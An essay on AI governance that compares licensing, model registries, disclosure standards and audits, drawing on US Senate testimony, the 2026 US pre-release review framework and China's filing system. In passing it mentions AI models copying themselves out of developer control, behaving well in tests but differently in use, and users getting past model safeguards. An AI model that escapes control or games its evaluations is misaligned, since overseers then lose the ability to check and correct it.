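# Open standards for AI transparency and data privacy as an alternative to licences and registries of approved models

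## Licences, registries and open standards as ways to oversee AI

Governments can oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring developers to get a licence before they release a system, or by keeping an official registry in which developers must list their systems. They can also set common rules for what developers disclose, how they handle personal data and how outsiders check their claims, and let anyone who follows the rules release a system. These rules usually rest on open standards, which are technical specifications that anyone can help write and anyone may use without permission or royalties. Since 2023, people in technology policy have argued over whether such standards could replace licences and registries, or whether some systems are dangerous enough that a public authority must be able to block their release.

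A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data and only in small part from rules written by hand. Training sets the values of a very large number of internal settings, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, often a different organisation such as a bank or a hospital, puts it to use.

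### One small company under three sets of rules

Suppose a company of five people downloads a general language model and trains it further on hospital discharge letters to produce a model that rewrites such letters in plain words for patients. The company is the developer. A hospital that buys the model and puts it on its patient website is the deployer.

Suppose first that the country licenses medical models, meaning the company may not release its model without permission from a public authority. The five of them send in test results, an account of the training data and a description of their security, perhaps with a fee, and wait. The authority can approve, refuse, or approve on conditions, and it can take the licence back later. If the company finds that its model garbles drug doses and retrains it, somebody has to work out whether the old licence covers the new version.

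With a registry, the company files a form giving the model's name, size, training data and purpose. In the lightest version, the form is only a notice, and the company can release the model the same day. In a heavier version, the company can't put the model on the market until the registry office accepts the entry, so the registry works as a licence even if the statute doesn't call it one.

Under open standards, the company doesn't need anyone's approval before release. It answers the questions in a published specification for model disclosures, which are information that a developer gives to the public, customers or a regulator. The questions cover where the letters came from, how the company removed patients' names, and how often a summary gets a dose wrong. A protocol, a standard for how two systems exchange messages, could let the hospital's purchasing software fetch the answers directly.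 In an audit, someone outside the company would rerun the dose test on new letters and report whether the published error rate holds up. If it doesn't, the hospital may cancel and a regulator may impose a fine if the law provides for one, but these consequences come after release.

An open standard can be voluntary, or a statute can make it compulsory and punish those who ignore it. The dispute is therefore about whether to require prior permission, rather than whether to regulate at all. A licensing system also needs standards, because the authority must have something to test applicants against.

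The word "licence" is confusing here because the company in the example already holds a copyright licence, under which the original developer lets others copy and alter the downloaded model. That licence is a private arrangement and has nothing to do with a regulator's permission.

"Open" also has several meanings. An open standard is a document. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and pass on, and an open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. None of these implies the others. A company can publish a disclosure in the standard form while keeping its model secret, and a developer can release an open-weight model with no documentation. *A Global Declaration on Free and Open AI*, a statement by the Washington think tank ITIF and some twenty co-signatories, uses "open" to mean transparency, but mainly in the sense that governments should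 not manipulate what models say. The signatories want governments to leave people free to build and share models, and to work with companies on standards, but they put no duty of disclosure on developers.

### How the dispute began

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capability. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records Senator John Kennedy later asking the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman first proposed a federal body that would license work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He then proposed a set of safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's control, and independent audits.

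Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to set a threshold for licensing was by the amount of computing that goes into a model. He would have preferred to base it on capabilities, such as being able to help create new biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold. He also conceded that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful ones to come.

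The first objections came at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency that regulates the technology itself, she answered "I don't think so", though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported both an agency and a safety review before wide release, but he warned that regulators could fall under the industry's influence and end up with rules so heavy that they "keep out the little players". Later critics took up this warning. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough to cover the technology. When Altman suggested that generated images should carry a label, she pointed out that this did not require licensing.

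Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, proposed the main alternative to licensing before Altman spoke. In his opening remarks, he called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also had doubts about agencies, and warned that if a new one lacked money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around 'em".

Others objected in the months that followed, among them the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, called a licence "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio spectrum, and in Wheeler's account they came to protect the businesses that held them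 rather than the public. He also doubted that licensing would prevent unlicensed AI. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thought freely downloadable models would make pirate AI possible in a similar way.

Wheeler preferred standards that bind everybody, such as the FCC's technical limits for any device that gives off a radio signal, including the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. But he did not support relying on standards alone. He also wanted a new federal agency to oversee the writing of the standards and enforce them, because the standards that industry writes for itself leave out the technology's effects on people. Devices like the toy also carry a certification seal, which makes the FCC's system somewhat like one that requires permission.

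By May 2025 Altman sounded different. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

The 2023 proposal was partly international. Marcus had suggested a world agency for AI, and Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the idea as "a U.S. or global agency" that would license the most powerful systems. A global registry of approved models would be different from such an agency, and none seems to exist. Existing official lists, such as the European Union's database of high-risk systems and China's filings, each belong to one jurisdiction, and the Carnegie Endowment published a well-known proposal for a national registry in July 2023.

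### The case for open standards as premises

People who prefer open standards tend to run several claims together. It helps to pull them apart, because different evidence bears on each.

1. **Open standards spread more widely than permission does.** They can reach small developers, downloadable models and foreign companies, where a licensing authority has little grip. Low adoption would count against this.
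2. **They let outsiders check.** If every developer reports the same things in the same form, then customers and researchers can compare models and test what the developers say. The premise fails if most statements go unverified.
3. **They cost small developers less.** Following a free specification should take less money and time than an application and a wait. Figures on the cost of compliance could settle this.
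4. **They do not depend on one authority's judgement.** A slow, mistaken or captured agency cannot block a release if nobody needs its approval. But somebody still writes the standard, so the premise holds only if that process is harder to capture than an agency.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The argument also requires that releases rarely cause harm that later penalties cannot undo, or at least that such harm is manageable. A fine cannot recover weights that thousands of people have already copied. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is probably about how likely such a release is, and evidence about paperwork will not change anyone's mind about that.

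### Four kinds of rule and their weak points

The most systematic early comparison is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), by eleven lawyers and computer scientists, most of them at Stanford. It examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are each technically possible, whether a government could run them, and which other goals they would damage. The table gives the paper's classification of the usual form of each and summarises the weak points. The paper stresses that real proposals mix the types.

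| | Disclosure | Registration | Licensing | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule demands | Developers or deployers tell the public about a system | Developers or deployers tell the government about a system | Developers meet set criteria before they build or release | An auditor verifies that a system follows rules or standards |
| Does the public get the information? | Yes | No | Maybe | No |
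| Does government review or approve? | No | To a limited extent | Yes | Yes |
| Does it apply before release? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak points | Nobody may verify the statements | Entry criteria may miss the risky models | Tests are hard to set for a model with no fixed use; incumbents gain | Agreed measures are scarce; independence is hard to secure |

Of the four approaches, disclosure is the closest to what supporters of open standards have in mind, but Guha and colleagues have doubts about it. They argue that disclosures work best when readers can understand them, act on them and verify them. Common terms and a common form make disclosures easier to understand, which is a point in favour of standards. Verification is the main problem, even for US food labels, which look like a model of transparency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped randomly sampling food products long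 ago, and government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of some 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

In a second case, which concerns AI directly, a 2020 presidential order told US federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection at first left out its face-scanning system. Large agencies did better than small ones. These results count against the first premise as well as the third, but they are limited evidence because agencies filling in an inventory under loose definitions differ from companies following a precise specification.

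Registration has a different problem, which is deciding who must register. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so proposals use proxies such as a model's size or the computing used to train it. These proxies quickly become outdated as smaller models improve, and companies design around them. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell just under the limit. Enforcement can also be weak. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal rules on reporting results, and officials were reluctant to impose penalties. Still, unlike the other tools on their own, a registry gives each model a fixed identity, so that two reports of an accident can refer to the same model.

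General-purpose models are hard to license because they have no single use to test for. A crash test works because everyone knows what a car is for, but a regulator would have to set the pass mark for a model without knowing what people will do with it. The regulator would also have to decide which updates need a fresh application. Licensing looks much more workable where the use is narrow, and the FDA had approved 950 medical devices with AI in them by August 2024. The evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of health care, and others in which it raised barriers to entry and did wider economic damage. They also think licensing is especially open to regulatory capture, as Marcus had feared.

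Auditing partly remedies the weakness of disclosure, but auditors need something definite to measure, and methods for evaluating privacy or robustness lag well behind the principles lawmakers write down. It is also hard to keep auditors independent when the company they audit pays them. The paper found no US agency with the position or resources to do the audits itself.

For the five-person company, the most important point from Guha and colleagues is that one of the four can work as another. If an office has to approve entries in a registry, the government has become a licensor. If a disclosure rule costs so much to follow that only a few organisations can afford to comply, it works as a licence or a ban. A compulsory open standard with several hundred questions and a mandatory outside audit could keep the company's discharge-letter model off the market as surely as a refusal would, even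 if nobody had decided to refuse it. The third premise therefore depends far more on what a given standard requires than on whether its specification is free to download.

The same team's short version, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), recommends starting with mandatory or voluntary reports of harmful incidents and with third-party audits under government oversight. It argues that the government could learn about risks from both without drastically expanding its capacity. Reporting would require agreement on what counts as an incident, and auditing would require agreement on what to measure. In 2024, Guha and colleagues found no technical consensus on the standards that any of the four kinds of rule would need.

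## How a licensing regime works, from application to refusal

Most proposals to license AI models start from the way the FDA approves new drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well the comparison holds. It calls the FDA's approach approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before some later step, such as selling it, and then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

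A rule that only requires tests is not a licensing regime. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, required developers to report certain test results but did not tie those results to any approval. An agency's power to refuse approval changes how firms act long before it refuses anyone. They test more than they otherwise would, because the agency's bar for going to market is usually higher than their own, and they follow its instructions on how to test. Most of the expense comes from this testing rather than from the decision itself. A drug company also expects to submit more products later, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. AI developers release new models often, so they would presumably have the same incentive.

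### The steps and where each can fail

The authority first has to define what needs a licence. A drug regulator licenses a molecule, which stays the same whoever makes the pills. Models are harder to define because anyone with the weights can train a model further, and a customer can connect it to software that gives it new abilities. Either change can alter the risk, so it is unclear whether the five-person company with the hospital letters would need its own licence or could rely on the original developer's.

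The same difficulty makes evidence harder to pool. Reports on thousands of patients can be pooled because the patients all took the same drug. But if a hundred companies run altered versions of one model, an accident with one version may reveal little about the others.

The authority also has to decide which activity requires a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider training a model, releasing its weights, and giving customers access to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Unlike a failed drug that is kept off the market, an unreleased model can still cause harm, because a thief can copy its weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centres where they train.

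The regime then needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. Guha and colleagues' objection to computing power as a proxy for danger applies here too. Altman prefers a threshold based on what a model can do, which avoids that problem but means someone has to test a model to determine whether the regime's testing requirement applies to it.

The comparison with drug licensing is perhaps weakest when it comes to collecting evidence. Drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, so toxicologists know how to measure liver damage and have a good idea of how it affects patients. A large trial can show how often a new drug causes it. But nobody has a full list of what could go wrong with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and nobody can give a probability for many of the risks on any list.

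The usual way to test a model is red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. In a 2024 paper, Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators run, which cover only the disasters somebody has thought of. Such tests existed before the 2008 crisis, but they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. The problem is probably smaller for some dangers, such as hacking, which is among the easier abilities to measure because an attack on a test network either works or fails.

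Even good tests are of little use if the regulator doesn't see the results. It may not know that a developer exists, may see only some of the results, or may examine the original model and never see a modified one. Drug companies have to register a compound before they try it on people, which makes trials hard to hide. Banks are supervised even more closely. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Frontier AI had nothing comparable when Carpenter and Ezell wrote.

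The authority then has to decide whether to approve the model. If it refused every model for which someone could imagine a catastrophe, it would approve nothing. The FDA often accepts a stand-in for the outcome it cares about, such as tumour growth in place of the patient's death, so that it doesn't have to wait for that outcome. AI regulators would need test scores that track real harm about as well, but there are no established ones for catastrophic risks. Ordinary US administrative procedure may also be too slow for the pace of AI, as Mark and Scher, who favour approval rules, concede.

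The regulator has to keep monitoring a product after approving it. The FDA inspects factories, collects reports of side effects and can require further studies, but companies often do not finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies.

Revoking a licence works for a model that runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer can switch it off. The decision to license an open-weight model is close to final once people have downloaded it, because the developer can't switch off their copies.

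The authority also has to find developers who never apply. In medicine, insurers help by generally paying only for listed products from recognised providers, which makes unapproved drugs hard to sell. AI has no equivalent yet. Big training runs need big data centres, so the companies that rent out computing power might notice them, but developers could still move to countries with looser rules.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They mainly hope that governments will learn from lighter rules first, as happened with drugs. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not stop a company from launching one. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked from 1962. In between, pharmacologists and statisticians developed much of the science that the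 reviews needed. Registration and incident reports could play a similar part for AI.

Countries will not necessarily enter a race to the bottom. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA but moved towards its standards over time. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach gives no protection if one of the worst harms comes early.

### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that a malicious developer would simply not apply. Governments would have to monitor data centres to catch such developers, and do so more harshly each year as training got cheaper.

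As evidence, they cited a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance. At that rate, a training run costing $100 million would cost a little over $2 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of early 2023, would cost less than $1 million to train. Training it took 384 graphics processors 60 days, which would cost between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly rental prices they quote. Their estimate therefore depends on prices near the bottom of that range or a bulk discount. Many organisations could still afford such a training run.

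They also claimed that licensing would leave only a few companies able to build the best models. Thousands of apps would then share the same security holes. If every employer used the same hiring model, a job applicant it rejected might be turned down everywhere. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots may talk about and gain even more influence over AI policy. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted academics, companies and non-profit groups to build and test frontier models alongside one another.

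An obvious reply is that these two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a licence that anyone can ignore can't protect the incumbents from competition.

The reply is good, but it does not refute the argument, because the two complaints can be true of different people. A hospital will not buy from an unlicensed company, so the five-person firm obeys the rule or closes. A criminal group running a downloaded model has no such customers to lose. Prohibitions on drugs such as opiates seem to work like this: fewer people use them legally, perhaps fewer use them at all, and a larger share of the remaining users are breaking the law. A licence would still achieve something, because fewer people would have powerful models. Whether that justifies the licence depends on how much of the danger comes from those who still have them.

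It also matters whether the threshold stays fixed. The number of people who can train a model of a given ability grows every year, but the cost of training the most advanced models was rising quickly when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. An authority that raised its threshold to keep up with the frontier would therefore have only a few companies to watch, but the models it had worried about two years earlier would no longer need a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing the top models might gain "a few years of time". They did not think this was much, though it could be valuable if people used the time to fix the software that such models can attack.

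### India in 2024 and the United States in 2026

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After start-ups protested, a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to label such models as possibly unreliable. The requirement lasted two weeks, which is too short to show how applications would have fared.

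The United States moved in the opposite direction, from voluntary testing towards something like permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, and many of the other leading laboratories joined later. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, favours building on this arrangement because it needs no new law. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for informing the public about the testing.

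In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days many accounts describe.

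Under section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or preclearance. Just Security observed that the president would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully, and that the order did not cite one.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from letting foreign nationals, wherever they were, use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without an export licence. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had opened to the public. The department apparently acted because of a report that users could get past the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

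The ban's legal basis was doubtful. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, yet it applied the ban to foreigners of every nationality. It also had to treat a chat with a model as an export. US rules do count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable never receives the weights or the source code, and the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument was probably that a rival could distil the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat handing over the finished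 program as this kind of export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the letter on these grounds.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and had limited access "at the request of the US government". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described these first users as vetted by the federal government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

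Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this was licensing, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. People with quite different politics agreed. Dean Ball, who would rather have certified auditors check the laboratories, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had set up an involuntary preapproval regime, regardless of its wording. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

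The label seems fair for June and early July. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it would have risked government action against its main product. Still, this evidence covers only two models in one month. It also counts partly against Kapoor and Narayanan, because one letter was enough for enforcement when a well-known American company ran the model on its own machines. Their argument is stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

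An official confirmed on 3 August that the Trump administration's AI framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to look at it, Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said Trump's advisers had told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the voluntary tests for now. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

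The companies at the meeting learned the details, but the public did not. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the big companies that have read the rules, since the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption makes this less of a problem for developers who publish their weights. A start-up with a closed model near the threshold is worse off, because it can't look up what the government will want.

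Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. By 13 October the White House had published nothing. Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers and whether companies that take part may share their models with foreign governments.

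The government answered the lawsuit on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the accompanying index, which lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government gave several grounds for secrecy, including grave damage to national security. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. As of early November 2026, the framework remained unpublished.

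Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, and the latest from 17 September, so officials were still clearing early users after GPT-5.6 was on general sale. Conner points out how much power this gives them, since an administration could secretly clear its own party's national committee to use a new model before an election and leave out the other party's.

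Like drug approval, the American system for AI models has a veto of sorts, but outsiders can check little else about it. A drug company knows what the FDA will ask for and roughly how the agency will judge the answers, but the threshold for AI models is classified, and no developer outside the White House meeting can prepare for the review. In July, the Congressional Research Service raised a different worry, that a voluntary scheme misses any developer who stays out of it. A scheme that companies are afraid to refuse would miss fewer developers, but it would depend on an export power that may not stand up in court.

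The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to restrict a model, but as a temporary power granted by Congress, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a legal power to block dangerous releases.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

A statute would resolve the objection that the president lacks authority, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Whether that protection extends to model weights is an open question.

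The nearest precedent is also about export licences. In the 1990s, US arms export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, as Mark and Scher read the decision, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't readily read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is not settled nationally.

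Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code than like Snuffle. Engineers discuss training algorithms with each other, which makes those algorithms a form of communication that the First Amendment probably protects. But nobody discusses billions of weights one by one, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. A court might find the distinction less clear, because some researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a language model's function is to produce language. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it.

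If the First Amendment does apply, a licence becomes a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops speech before it happens. US courts almost never allow an outright ban. The Supreme Court, for example, refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts allow licensing schemes more readily than bans, provided the schemes include clear criteria, a prompt decision, review by a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

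A licensing regime's chances in court also depend on what the authority tests for. Courts are more lenient with rules that ignore the content of speech, and since the Bernstein case they have often upheld restrictions on software because the rules were aimed at what the software does. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend on that ground, because it depends on the content of the answer. If a court treated the test as a rule about content, the government would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule restricts little more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think it could succeed. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.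 They read the case to mean that preventing harms that have not happened yet can count as a compelling interest.

The Fable letter would have done badly by these standards. The department sent it in secret and without warning, and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The government would also need to show more than that weights are not speech, because the letter also cut people off from the model's answers, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does protect.

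## How registries of models work and when registration becomes approval

Registries of models differ widely in what an entry covers, who can read it and what happens to a developer who never files one. Some end up working as licences, although registering a model should be less work for a developer than applying for a licence.

### Two designs for a national registry

In July 2023, two months after Altman's testimony, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, in which Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They wanted a law requiring anyone who develops a model slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the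 weights and the data, and the office would keep the descriptions confidential to protect trade secrets.

It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so the rule would bind customers as well as developers. A developer who filed a deceptive or inadequate description would at least lose its registration. Hadfield and her co-authors expected most companies to comply, and thought the few that tried to avoid even this small duty would deserve a closer look from law enforcement.

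A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design. An entry would give the developer's legal name and contact details, the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the amount, type and origin of its training data, an outline of its architecture, and whether its weights are public. The developer would also explain how it protects the model from theft, what its own tests found, what the model is for, and how it monitors the model after release. Developers already have most of this information, so filing should not burden them much.

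A model would have to be on the registry if it passed any one of several thresholds:

- 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training;
- 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data;
- 10¹² parameters in use at a time;
- 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general limit, if the model learned mainly from data on a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or has proved able to help people work in one.

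McKernon and colleagues chose these example values to exclude every model deployed before January 2024, and accepted that the values would need constant revision. The five-person company with the hospital letters would probably not have to register, unless the model it downloaded was already above a threshold.

The design also covers new versions, which complicate any official list of models. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 people counted at least fifty under that name. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a whole family through its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded them by some margin, such as 20%, in size, computing, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name. To discourage developers from putting everything they make into one family, every member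 would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

Almost no one but officials could read the entries. The public could only look up whether a model was registered. McKernon and colleagues worry that if entries were public, competitors could copy a design and criminals could learn from test results how to misuse a model. They also admit that a private registry is easier to set up, partly because it faces less public scrutiny. This confidentiality is a real drawback, because it leaves outsiders almost no way to check developers' claims.

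### The step that turns a list into a gate

McKernon and colleagues rule out any licensing requirement in the registry itself because they thought tests of dangerous abilities were too immature for a regulator to know what to demand. Yet they also want to fine businesses that use a model that should be registered but isn't. They compare this to banks' duty to check who their customers are, and they like it because the government would not need a large staff to enforce it.

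Under a rule like that, whoever controls the list controls access to the market. Registration becomes approval when a model can't be released until the office accepts its entry, as with the heavier registry in the example of the five-person company. To withhold approval, the office needs only the power to leave a complete form pending until it is satisfied with the model.

Registration can also become approval when an office has the power to remove models. Under the Carnegie proposal, removing a model from the registry makes it illegal to use, as revoking a licence would. A statute could guard against this by limiting refusals to incomplete or false entries and by treating an entry as accepted after a fixed number of days. Without such limits, officials who worry about a model have a reason to delay its registration.

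### China's filing system

In China, registration became something like approval while the wording of the rule stayed almost the same. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, required companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion to file details within ten working days of starting the service. A company could launch first and file afterwards. The 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) refer back to that procedure.

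The practice is very different. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article published under the pseudonym Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructs it from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. The lawyers agreed on the main steps, though their accounts conflicted in places and the procedure kept changing.

A company normally begins with the older algorithm registration, which is largely a formality. It files online. The filing includes a business licence, identity papers for the person responsible for the algorithm, a security self-assessment, and details of the product such as its number of monthly users and its protections for young people (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*).

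If the public will use the product, the company then goes through a second, much harder procedure, which lawyers call large-model filing. It hands over its service agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so the authorities can try the model before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. A company that passes receives a filing number.

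A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has already filed can use a less demanding process and register the product with the local office. The five-person company probably could not use this process, because it has retrained its model and the hospital's patients would be using the result.

A company without a registration number may be unable to launch its service, or may have to take it down and pay a fine. In extreme cases, the people responsible face criminal charges. Some app stores now ask for the number before they list an app. Shenzhen has also offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

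Since 1 November 2025, the security assessment has been based on a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. The company must spot-check every source of training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It needs consent to train on personal information, and it may not collect data from websites that disallow crawlers. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. A forerunner of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, required companies to submit the assessment report when filing.

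China's approval process rests on a published specification, which Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek helped to draft and must themselves meet. Anyone can look up the pass mark, whereas American developers cannot look up the classified threshold of 2026. China has not published what officials try out on their test accounts, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political and other sensitive content to come first. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can properly verify everything companies send them.

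The latest official count is in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. By the end of October 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration. Ten months earlier there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC thus accepted about 50 filings a month in 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025. (Pi and colleagues count 5,822 entries up to November 2025, but theirs come from the older algorithm registration.)

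We can't judge from these totals how hard it is to get through, because the government publishes only the successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the filing, but 60 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch anything. Another lawyer said the regulator was struggling to keep up and considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models.

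The best-known delay is that of Apple Intelligence, which Apple launched in the United States in October 2024. China did not approve it until July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as Apple's reported partners, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). Tim Cook confirmed the approval in Shanghai that October, according to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (China Daily, 2026). The filing does not explain the whole 21-month delay, because Apple also had to find Chinese partners.

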